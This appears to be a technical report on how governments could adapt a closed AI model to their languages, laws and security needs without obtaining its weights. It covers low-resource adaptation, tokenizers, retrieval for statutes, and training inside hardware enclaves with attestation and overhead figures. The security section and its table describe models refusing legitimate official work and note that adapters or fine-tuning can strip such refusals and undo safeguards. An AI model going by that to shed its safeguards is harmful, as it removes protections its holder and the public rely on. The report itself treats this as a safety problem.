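# Fine-tuning shared AI models without access to their weights

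## What does it mean to adapt a model without seeing its weights?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies and public bodies use it to adapt a general model to a language, a profession or a body of rules. Whoever fine-tunes a model usually owns it or has downloaded a copy. Fine-tuning is harder when another party holds the model and does not share its weights, the numbers that make it up.

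Suppose a small country's government has access to an advanced foreign model. Its justice ministry finds that the model writes stiffly in the national language and that its answers about evictions sometimes rely on the law of larger countries. The ministry has decades of court decisions and wants to train the model on them. The company that built the model will run it for the ministry but won't hand over the weights, because nobody can take back a copy once it has been released.

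The ministry is invented, but OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes real governments that cannot build a leading model themselves and want the best available one adapted to their languages, laws and norms. It also reports a pilot in Estonia that fits ChatGPT to local school curricula. OpenAI sells such arrangements and so has an interest in finding demand for them, but its premise that few states could train a leading model alone is hard to dispute. Many of the states that cannot would rather have their own copy of a model, because access can stop suddenly. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both off for everyone.

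A shared model's *base weights* are the trained numbers that make it up before anyone adapts it. The *holder* is the company, state or group of states that controls them. A *beneficiary state* may use the model but may not possess its base weights. *Non-release* is the rule that no beneficiary obtains a readable copy of those weights. An *adaptation right* would be an agreed entitlement to train and run a modified version of the model despite non-release.

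### Why training has to read the weights

A language model converts text into numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results on. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough machines can run the model, copy it and retrain it however they like.

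Training repeats one loop many times. In the forward pass, the model processes an example, such as a paragraph from a court judgment, and predicts each next token. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. In language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite its gradient.

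Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and computes y = wx, with w = 3 and x = 2, and the right answer is 10. The forward pass gives 6, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient for w is 2(y − 10)x, or −16, so a larger w would lower the loss. A step of one hundredth of the gradient moves w to 3.16, which raises the output to 6.32 and lowers the loss to about 13.5. If x is itself the output of an earlier layer with its own weight, correcting that weight requires the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which is 2(y − 10)w. This formula contains w, so the backward pass can't correct the earlier weight without using w.

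Real layers have the same structure, with a matrix W in place of w. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, sets out the arithmetic. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. Full fine-tuning then takes three operations per matrix:

- the forward pass computes Wx;
- the backward pass computes Wᵀg (W with its rows and columns swapped, times g) and sends the result to the layer below;
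- the backward pass also multiplies every entry of g by every entry of x, which gives the gradient for W itself.

For an N × N matrix, each operation takes N² multiplications. The forward pass and the signal sent to the layer below both use the values in W.

Training therefore normally needs the weights in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the mathematical operations in inference, which is running a finished model and involves only a forward pass, also need direct access to the values. The processor needs this access, but the ministry's lawyers and engineers don't, as long as they can supply the examples, start the training and use the result.

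### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. The result is W + ΔW, and ΔW is as large as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix it changes, so that the product of two thin matrices can stand in for it. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, sets ΔW = BA, where A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r is the rank. The layer now computes

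**y = Wx + BAx**

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. (In practice a constant multiplies BA, but that doesn't matter here.) The trained A and B matrices from all the layers together form an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the base weights.

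An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W has 67,108,864 weights. Its rank-16 adapter consists of two smaller matrices, A (16 by 8,192) and B (8,192 by 16). Each has 131,072 numbers, so the adapter has 262,144, or 1/256 as many as W. At two bytes per number, W takes up about 134 megabytes and the adapter about half a megabyte. Hu and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. By using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix, they shrank the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

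A state can't train an adapter by itself, even though the adapter is small, because training still requires the base model's weights. The gradient for B comes from g and Ax, and the gradient for A comes from Bᵀg and x. W appears in neither, but computing x requires the base weights of all the layers below, and computing g requires those of all the layers above. By Thinking Machines' count, LoRA needs 2N² + 6Nr multiplications per matrix instead of 3N², which for the matrix above is about 135 million instead of 201 million, or 67 per cent. LoRA saves the third of the work that computes W's own gradient, but the other two thirds still requires W. The weights also have to stay in memory, so when Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, what remained was the size of the model itself. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) point out in *Offsite-Tuning* that adapter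 methods still require the entire set of weights, which puts either the model owner's secrets or the data owner's at risk.

LoRA is still attractive for an arrangement with many beneficiary states, because one copy of the base model can serve all of them, each with its own adapter. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and about 35 terabytes as full copies. The operator can keep W and BA separate and add their outputs for each request, or merge them once into a single matrix, W + BA, which runs as fast as the original. If W is secret, a merged model needs the same protection as the base weights, because anyone with both the merged matrix and the adapter can subtract BA to recover W.

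To test whether a change this small teaches the model enough, Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on open Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. The two methods learned equally well on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for correct answers, rank 1 was enough. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines found that this worked clearly worse than adapting the other large matrices in each layer, even when the number of trained weights was about equal.

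LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits per weight, and estimates that ordinary text contains around one bit per token. On those figures, the rank-16 adapter for one 8,192-wide matrix could memorise about half a million tokens, and a model with 500 such matrices about 260 million. This limit is rough, since useful learning takes less capacity than memorising and a higher rank raises the limit. The ministry's court decisions might well fit within it. *Continued pretraining*, further training on large amounts of raw text, often to teach a model a new language, can use many billions of tokens and would not fit.

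### Who must not see what

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to a confidential computation: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the machines. Neither owner should have to trust anyone else with its secret. In the ministry's case, the three parties are the holder, the beneficiary state and the *host*, meaning whoever physically controls the machines that run the model. Their paper covers only inference, where the secrets are the weights and the user's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning creates another secret, the adapter.

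| Asset | Who may read it | Who must not, if an outside company hosts | Who must not, if the beneficiary state hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Holder | Beneficiary state and host | Beneficiary state, although it runs the machines |
| The state's data | Beneficiary state | Holder and host | Holder |
| Adapter | Beneficiary state, in most designs | Host, and the holder unless it has a right to inspect | Holder, unless it has a right to inspect |

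The state and the holder of the base weights have conflicting interests in who can access the adapter. The adapter is trained on the state's data and may reveal something about them, so a ministry that trained on police files would want to keep it from a foreign company. The holder has reason to inspect it, because an adapter can undo the model's safeguards. The holder may also hesitate to release the adapter, since it is derived partly from the base weights, although its small size limits how much it could reveal about them.

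If the beneficiary state hosts the model itself, its data can stay in the country on its own machines. The remaining risk to the data is that the holder's software might send them out, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic would have all parties audit the source code. The base weights, however, become harder to protect. To steal them from an outside host, the state would have to break into the host's building or bribe its staff, but as its own host it already has the hardware and can take as long as it likes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count installation on a customer's premises among the uses of confidential computing, and they assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected part of the machine. For models with dangerous capabilities, they also relay a recommendation from RAND, a US research institute, that the protection should withstand physical attacks.

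Ordinary commercial practice exposes either the customer's data or the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues describe the two standard options. The customer can send its data, such as court files, to the model's owner for training, which keeps the weights as safe as before but lets the owner see the data. Or the owner can send the whole model to the customer, which releases the weights. Federated learning, in which many users train on their own data and send back only the updated model, also exposes the weights because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, every participant has a full copy of the model.

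### Computing on what nobody may read

The remaining options are meant to keep both secrets at once. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) lists protected hardware and homomorphic encryption among the tools for building and sharing AI models confidentially.

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. The weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside the enclave. Even the operating system cannot access the enclave's memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools that would show what the program is doing.

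*Attestation* is a report, signed by the hardware, of which software an enclave has loaded. The report contains a fingerprint of that software, which the holder compares with the fingerprint of the version it has approved. The holder's key server releases the key to the weights only if the two match.

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. As defined in *PEC tools*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, each party learns only what it could work out from its own input and output. One common technique splits every secret number into random-looking pieces, and the servers calculate with those pieces. For example, a weight of 5 might become 1,203 on one server and −1,198 on another.

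*Homomorphic encryption* (HE) lets one party compute on another party's data while the data stay encrypted. The computing party has no key and sees only encrypted values. When the key's owner decrypts the result, it is the same as if the computation had been done on the unencrypted data.

With either kind of cryptography, it matters a great deal which asset is encrypted. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) splits the LoRA formula into its two terms. The data owner keeps the adapter and computes BAx on its own machine, while a server computes Wx on an encrypted x. This keeps the data and the adapter private, but the server uses W unencrypted. That did no harm in the paper's experiment because the base model was a public Llama model with about a billion weights. The ministry needs W to be protected as well.

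An *emulator* is a smaller, deliberately degraded copy of a model, used in its place during training. In Xiao and colleagues' scheme, the model's holder sends the data owner the emulator and a few of the model's real layers, which serve as the adapter. The data owner trains those layers on its own machines and sends them back, and the holder puts them into the full model. The emulator has to resemble the model closely enough for the training to carry over, but perform poorly enough that the holder is willing to give it away.

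## What do states want to change, and which changes need training?

All of these protections cost money or reduce speed, and a state needs most of them only if it has to train the model. It should therefore check which of its complaints require training to fix. The justice ministry's complaint about stiff prose may well require it, but its complaint about foreign eviction law probably doesn't, because the model can read the right statute when it answers.

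That method, called *retrieval*, uses a search program to find relevant documents, such as the current tenancy act, and add them to the model's input alongside the question. *Prompting* adds instructions or worked examples to the input. Neither changes any weights, so any customer with ordinary access can use both, but the model must process the added material again with every request and can process only a limited amount at once. An adapter, full fine-tuning and continued pretraining all store the change permanently.

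### Language

Complaints about language range from the wrong slang to near-total incomprehension. At the mild end, *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, reports that models often give Latin American users phrases from Spain. It suggests using adapters to add local slang, such as Argentina's "pibe". A model that makes this mistake can already write Spanish, so an instruction to write as Argentines do might be enough.

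Teaching a model a spoken dialect takes training. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) compares two ways of training Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, on Swiss German. LoRA cut the word error rate from 28.56 to 26.28 per cent, and full fine-tuning cut it to 25.60. Full fine-tuning used about twice as many hours of audio, so the small difference may not be due to the method.

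Demand is strongest where public services depend on a language that the big developers neglect. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, quotes the founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company that sells a Cantonese model. The founder, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says AI is useless in Hong Kong unless it covers the Cantonese used in schools, health care and policing.

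Instructions can't teach a model a language it has barely learned, so national projects have mostly turned to continued pretraining. In *EstLLM* (2026), Dorkin, Purason and colleagues trained two open 8-billion-weight models on a mixture that included 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, along with English, code, mathematics and instruction data to preserve the models' existing abilities. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models to Southeast Asian languages (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026). Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and added about 230 billion words of regional text. Its weights came out in June 2026 without any evaluation scores, so Vladimir Araujo tested the model independently in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*.

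| Project and starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EstLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | Eight Estonian tests, average | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| EstLLM, Apertus 8B | Same | 63.6 | 68.0 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Seven Southeast Asian languages, average | 46.89 | 51.57 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Same | 49.30 | 63.44 |
| Latam-GPT, Llama 3.1 70B | Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 37.6 | 39.5 |
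| Latam-GPT, Llama 3.1 70B | General knowledge and reasoning in Spanish | 61.5 | 45.8 |

(For Latam-GPT, "before" is Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same base model.)

The larger SEA-LION model improved most in languages the starting model handled poorly. Its Burmese score rose from 4.98 to 31.35 and its Tamil score from 21.83 to 56.35, while its score in Indonesian, which the starting model already handled well, rose only from 70.78 to 73.10. Continued pretraining accounts for only part of these gains. It used 33.5 billion tokens and about 6,000 GPU-hours, and a much larger Nvidia model then corrected the new model's answers during a further round of training.

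Latam-GPT gained two points on regional culture but lost sixteen on general ability. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, but can't confirm it without the unpublished intermediate weights. In the Estonian project, Llama lost much less. Its average on three English tests fell from 76.9 to 75.4.

Dorkin and colleagues also subtracted Meta's base weights from Meta's instruction-trained weights and added half the difference to their own Llama model. This raised its score for following instructions in Estonian from 51.7 to 61.4. A beneficiary state could not do this alone with a closed model. The subtraction requires both sets of original weights, so the holder would have to do it.

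### The tokenizer problem

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and it runs before the model uses any of its weights. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, a fixed rule first cuts the text into chunks. A list of merges then joins common sequences of characters inside each chunk into tokens. The model uses each token's number to look up a row in its embedding matrix, and the first layer receives that row.

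*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) traces much of Nepali's difficulty to the fixed rule. The rule allows only letters inside a word, but Unicode, the standard for digital characters, classes Nepali vowel signs as marks. Every vowel sign therefore starts a new chunk, and *nepālko sarkār*, "government of Nepal", splits into six chunks. Llama 3 ends up using 2.58 times as many tokens for Nepali as for the same text in English, and Qwen3 uses 4.42 times as many.

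LoRA adds BAx to a layer's output for each token, after the text has been split into tokens. An adapter may help the model interpret the fragmented words, but it can't reduce the number of tokens. The state still pays for 4.42 tokens of Nepali for every token the same text would take in English, and waits longer for each answer. An input limit of 100,000 tokens holds only as much Nepali as would take about 23,000 tokens in English.

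Extra vocabulary alone doesn't help much either, because merges can't cross the boundaries between chunks. The ratio could not fall below 2.19 however many merges Chaudhary added to Llama 3. Changing the rule that splits text into chunks and adding 32,000 tokens lowered it to 1.01.

Every new token, however, needs a row in the embedding matrix and another in the output matrix that scores possible next tokens (some models use one matrix for both). If each row has 8,192 numbers, 32,000 new tokens add 262 million weights, or twice that with separate matrices. Chaudhary sets each new row to the average of the rows for the old fragments that the token replaces, which requires reading the holder's embedding matrix. A state would need the holder's help, or a program that computes these averages inside protected hardware. The host would also have to load a different vocabulary for each state.

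It is less clear how much a bad tokenizer harms quality. Chaudhary trained small Llama and Qwen models on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English, then measured how many bits they needed to predict each byte of unseen Nepali. Llama scored 0.471 with its original tokenizer, 0.483 with extra merges and 0.509 with the changed rule, where lower is better. The original tokenizer also scored best on Qwen. These models had about a billion weights or fewer, and a larger training budget might reverse the order.

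*SEA-LION-v4.8* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that more data can't fully make up for an inefficient tokenizer. The model's developers kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so each sentence takes more computation to process. The tokenizer plausibly held back the model's performance too, but this isn't proven, because they trained no version with another tokenizer and Tamil still gained 34 points.

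For most states, the easiest solution would be for the holder to improve the tokenizer for everyone. Qwen's developers seem to have done roughly this between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, when they changed the splitting rule and enlarged the vocabulary. Nepali's ratio fell from 4.42 to 2.20.

### How much can an adapter learn?

The Estonian project updated all of its models' weights. A holder would much prefer to use an adapter if it could do the same job. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the classic test of this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using both raw text and question-answer sets, and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The scores below are the highest share of test problems solved.

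| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.263 | 0.224 |
| Raw mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 0.642 | 0.634 |

On raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. On questions and answers, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning, but for coding it did so only at the highest rank. After four passes through the coding questions, LoRA scored 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64.

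Thinking Machines' later study also found that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning on very large datasets, but it reported better results for LoRA on smaller ones. Part of the difference may be that Thinking Machines measured loss, whereas Biderman and colleagues counted working programs. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain it. A rank-64 adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 160 million weights. At two bits per weight and one bit per token, it could hold four times the coding dataset, yet it still fell short of full fine-tuning. A state should treat the two-bit rule as an upper limit and try several ranks. It should also retune the learning rate (the size of the training steps), since both teams found that LoRA works best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning.

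The same arithmetic suggests that an adapter would have struggled with the Estonian corpus. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion weights, enough to memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. The Estonian text alone had six times as many tokens. Some developers teach a language through LoRA anyway. *Soro* (2026), a report on a Tajik model, describes continued pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 through LoRA, at rank 128 for the 12-billion-weight version and rank 64 for the 27-billion-weight version. The model's developers chose high ranks because it had to learn new linguistic knowledge as well as new behaviour.

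LoRA's clear advantage is that it forgets less than full training. After 20 billion tokens of code, Biderman and colleagues' fully trained model averaged 0.545 on three tests of general ability, while the model trained with a rank-256 adapter averaged 0.617. When they trained on mathematics instead, the two methods differed very little. A state worried about Latam-GPT's sixteen-point loss might accept slower learning in return for less forgetting.

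For modest multilingual tasks, LoRA and full fine-tuning may perform almost equally well on average. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found an average difference of 0.04 percentage points in a small comparison at rank 32. But for individual combinations of task and language, the two methods agreed only about 67 per cent of the time on whether training helped or hurt, so a ministry with one language and one task can infer little from the average.

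### Law

Statutes change too often for training to be a good way to store them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7 per cent cite law since amended or repealed. The share is 67.1 per cent for Supreme Court decisions. If the justice ministry's country resembles Thailand, about half of its old court decisions would teach the model some law that no longer applies.

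Retrieval avoids this only if it finds the right version of the law. In one Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment. The statute then in force did not list siblings as heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text wrongly awards her the money. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the correct sections in either the old or the current wording and graded the answers on the Thai Bar Council's ten-point scale. Using the current wording lowered scores by 0.25 points where the section had changed and by 0.79 where it no longer existed. A dated archive of statutes avoids both losses. It also lets officials update the text the day the law changes, without retraining anything.

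Of the 33 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked, 27 did better with a search tool than from memory. Six did worse, so some models need practice in searching. Without the tool, only five open models could recall any Thai law. US results also favour retrieval. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested STARA, a search system built around the structure of statutes, on unemployment law in all 50 states. STARA was right 83 per cent of the time, ahead of two commercial products. Many of its apparent errors were valid provisions that the US Department of Labor's official compilation had missed, and correcting for those raised its accuracy to 92 per cent.

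Procedures are a better subject for training. Brookings mentions Argentine tax filings and Chile's public health insurance, where a model has to know the forms and carry out the steps in order. Retrieval can supply the forms and deadlines. If officials also want every draft to follow a court's layout and manner of reasoning, they could train an adapter on a few thousand good examples. LoRA should have ample capacity for a dataset of that size. The ministry could use its old judgments as examples, provided it tells the model to take the law from the archive.

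States may also want the model to follow national rules on content, such as a ban on naming children in court reports. A prompt can state the rule, but training an adapter on examples may make the model follow it more consistently in long conversations. Neither method guarantees compliance, so a ministry bound by the rule would still want a separate check on the output.

### Security

Published evidence is thinnest on this question, partly because governments doing this work have little reason to publish it. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model whose training text included the names and vocabulary of Latin American cyber-response agencies. The paper can't show whether this helped, because a bug in the test program gave every model a zero. The judgements below therefore rest mostly on how these methods work elsewhere.

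Classified facts suit retrieval better than training. A document store can check each official's clearance before it releases a file, and staff can delete a file they should not have added. Once an adapter has been trained on a mixture of secret files, anyone who uses it might extract information from any of them. A state could train one adapter per clearance level, but removing a single fact would still mean retraining. Retrieved files still need protection, because they pass through the host's machines.

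Military and cyber work also involves skills, such as tracing an intrusion through a network's logs. Reinforcement learning is an option when a program can check the result, and it needs few trainable weights. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, a model tried about 10,000 problems 32 times each. If each attempt yields one bit of information, the run yields about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. An adapter should be enough for similar cyber tasks, as long as the model already succeeds sometimes. If it never succeeds, it gets no reward to learn from and may first need continued pretraining on the field's literature.

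Refusals can block legitimate official work, for example when a cyber agency asks a model to analyse captured malware. Sometimes the model only lacks context, and a prompt that explains the task is enough. Training can remove refusals more thoroughly, which also makes it a safety problem. Some refusals come from separate filters that the supplier runs around the model, and only the holder can switch those off, because an adapter has no effect on them.

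| Need | Prompting | Retrieval | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency in a language the model barely knows | Little use | Helps with terms | Partial, at high rank | Partial, if text is scarce | Best documented |
| Dialect and tone | Often enough in writing | Supplies examples | Good fit | Perhaps slightly better | Rarely worth it |
| Too many tokens per word | No | No | No | Only with a new vocabulary | Only with a new vocabulary |
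| Current statutes | Short texts only | Best | Goes out of date | Goes out of date | Background knowledge |
| Procedures and formats | Simple ones | Supplies forms and deadlines | Good fit | Little extra | Rarely worth it |
| Content rules | States the rule | Supplies details | More consistent | Little extra | Poor fit |
| Classified facts | Short texts only | Best | Mixes clearances | Mixes clearances | Mixes clearances |
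| Military and cyber skills | If the model has them | Supplies manuals and logs | Good fit if a program can check results | Worth testing with large datasets | If the field is new to the model |
| Refusals | Sometimes | Rarely | Can remove them | Can remove them | Unpredictable |

### Do the best models still need this?

Nearly all the gains above come from open models that were already weak in the language. A state with access to a leading closed model might find little left to fix, and there is good evidence of this for language. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same tasks in English and 12 Southeast Asian languages. On school mathematics, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in the eight languages with the least available text, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost only three or four points. The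 small open model Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93.2 to 36.2.

Han and colleagues' scores also give reason to doubt that heavy regional training helps much when a model is already decent. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the Gemma version of the previous SEA-LION release had about 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining in 11 languages. In the low-resource languages, SEA-LION v4 27B scored 83.8 on mathematics and ordinary Gemma 3 27B scored 83.6. On science, both scored 71.5. An older generation gained more. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports that continued pretraining raised Gemma 2 9B from 41.48 to 48.67 on a different set of regional tests.

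DeepSEA comes from Google researchers, and its tasks are mostly translations. A model can solve a translated sum by reasoning in English, and Han and colleagues found that models did better that way. Such a test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can write a natural-sounding judgment in Khmer. Even Gemini dropped from 87.9 to 81.7 on reading comprehension, and it translated into low-resource languages less well than into the others. Local knowledge is a separate question, and the results on it are mixed. Latam-GPT beat the newer Gemma 4 31B by 39.5 to 31.3 on the CHOCLO questions about Latin American culture, but Gemma won by 67.0 to 54.2 on a smaller test that people had reviewed.

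In law, the best models still have clear room to improve. The top model on the Thai test scored 7.78 out of 10 with search over the correct versions of the statutes, and the best open model scored 6.39. In *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates consultations with clients, GPT-5.5 scored 0.612 for legal reasoning under Chinese law and 0.512 under US law. The cases differ, and China has far more legal text than a small country, but legal reasoning is evidently hard for models even in their home jurisdiction. An adapter trained on one country's judgments might improve their legal reasoning, or the next general model might make the adapter unnecessary.

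The objection is therefore right about ordinary fluency in the languages tested, and partly right about law, where search meets much of the need. It is weaker for dialect, specialised procedures and secret tasks. Outsiders also can't measure how much a leading closed model would gain from continued pretraining, because they can't run that training.

A state can also adapt an open model that it holds itself, rather than a closed one. The founder of Votee AI told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models, and that the company trained its own for about $250,000. In blind comparisons by Estonian users, the best 8-billion-weight EstLLM model tied for first among open models with several much larger ones. A right to adapt a closed model is most useful to a state whose task is too hard for open models and depends on skills or habits that won't fit into a prompt.

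## How is an adapter trained inside a hardware enclave, and what does it cost?

Suppose the justice ministry wants a model that drafts rulings using the same kind of reasoning as its own courts. Open models do this badly, and the ministry has 200 million tokens of court decisions to train on. The holder agrees to let it train an adapter. Of the methods that hide both the weights and the data, an enclave is closest to ordinary training, because the chips protect both and the training software changes little.

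An enclave for AI work spans several chips. On the main processor, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each turn a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system) into an enclave. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the enclave to the GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic. The chips encrypt the data they send each other.

### One training job, step by step

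Nearly all of the inference procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out also applies to training. The main difference is that an adapter made from both sides' secrets has to leave the enclave at the end.

The job starts with the training program, a generic loader that contains no secrets, so the holder, the ministry and the host can all read its source code. The holder looks for any way the weights could leave the enclave, and the ministry does the same for its court files. Both should also check what the program reports while it runs, because a detailed enough log could leak the weights or the files. Whoever compiles the source could still add something to it. With a *reproducible build*, each party compiles the code itself and checks that it gets exactly the same file as the others. The hard part is checking the large outside libraries that training code uses, such as PyTorch, which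 few ministries could audit line by line.

The host then loads the program, and the chips attest to it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes an Intel report covering the software in the virtual machine and an Nvidia report covering the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified. The holder and the ministry can each compare the reported fingerprint with that of the file they compiled, but neither can inspect the chips, so both have to trust the chipmakers. Even security researchers struggle to examine Nvidia's system because it is proprietary and detailed specifications are scarce, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

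Next, the holder releases the key that decrypts the weights. The encrypted weights may already be on the host's disks, so the holder must guard the key. The enclave sends its attestation report with a public key it has just generated. The holder's key server checks the report and encrypts the weight key with that public key, so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The holder can log every release and keep the server offline except during approved jobs, and the agreement should settle who approves them. The holder must also remove old versions of the program from its list of accepted programs, because a retired version with a known bug could otherwise still get the key.

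The key server can run in the host's own cloud, which is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then technically access the key. The holder can instead run the server on its own premises, which takes careful engineering and a secure link. Alternatively, the enclave can generate the key and never release it, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require.

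A valid report shows which software is running on a genuine chip, but not where that chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly encrypt its data to a compromised one. None of the seven ways the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. Encrypting the weight key to a public key inside the signed report should make this diversion harder, but a holder would want experts to test this step in particular.

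The ministry also releases its data key from its own server after checking the same report. Training needs both keys, so either side can stop the job by withholding its key. Because the ministry can't see the weights, it can't check directly whether the holder has loaded the promised model or a weaker one. The agreed program could help by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, which the ministry can compare with the fingerprint of the model it already uses.

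Training then runs as usual, updating only the adapter. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's tools for tracing GPU work switch off in protected mode, so the parties see only what the agreed program reports. For the ministry, that might be the loss on a few hundred judgments kept out of the training set, which shows whether the adapter is learning. The holder might see a count of steps and tokens. The host sees encrypted traffic, power use and the length of the job. Because the host can switch the machine off at any time, the program should save its progress regularly, and it must encrypt each copy before writing it to the host's disks.

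Finally, the program encrypts the finished adapter with the agreed owner's public key and sends it out. That key should be part of the code whose fingerprint both sides have checked, or the host could substitute its own key. The ministry can test the adapter on new cases. The holder can confirm from the code that only matrices of the agreed size leave the enclave, although those might still reveal something about the base weights. To use the adapter, the ministry sends it back into an enclave that holds the base model, so it bears the overhead of protection during inference as well as training.

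### How much protection slows training

Asad and Grunseid of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai published the most relevant benchmark in June 2026. They trained models on one server with eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs, first with protection on and then with it off. Each pair of runs used the same GPUs and disks.

| Training run on eight GPUs | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
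|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper puts the normal overhead of protected training at 10 to 13 per cent and advises against 8-bit training, where the overhead was 24 per cent. It attributes the higher figure to 8-bit steps being shorter, so that communication takes up a larger share of each step. That doesn't fit the paper's own figures, in which the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even without protection.

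In the 41-billion-weight runs, each of the eight GPUs holds a slice of the weight matrices, and they combine their partial results in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the GPUs also send each token to whichever GPUs hold the weights it needs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting this traffic, since the arithmetic inside each GPU ran as fast as before. This is plausible, but they don't break down the training time. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption cut the speed of combining results from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. If that were the only cause of the 13 per cent slowdown, communication would have to take up about 70 per cent of each training step without encryption. Small transfers took about four times as long as usual, which may account for some of the slowdown.

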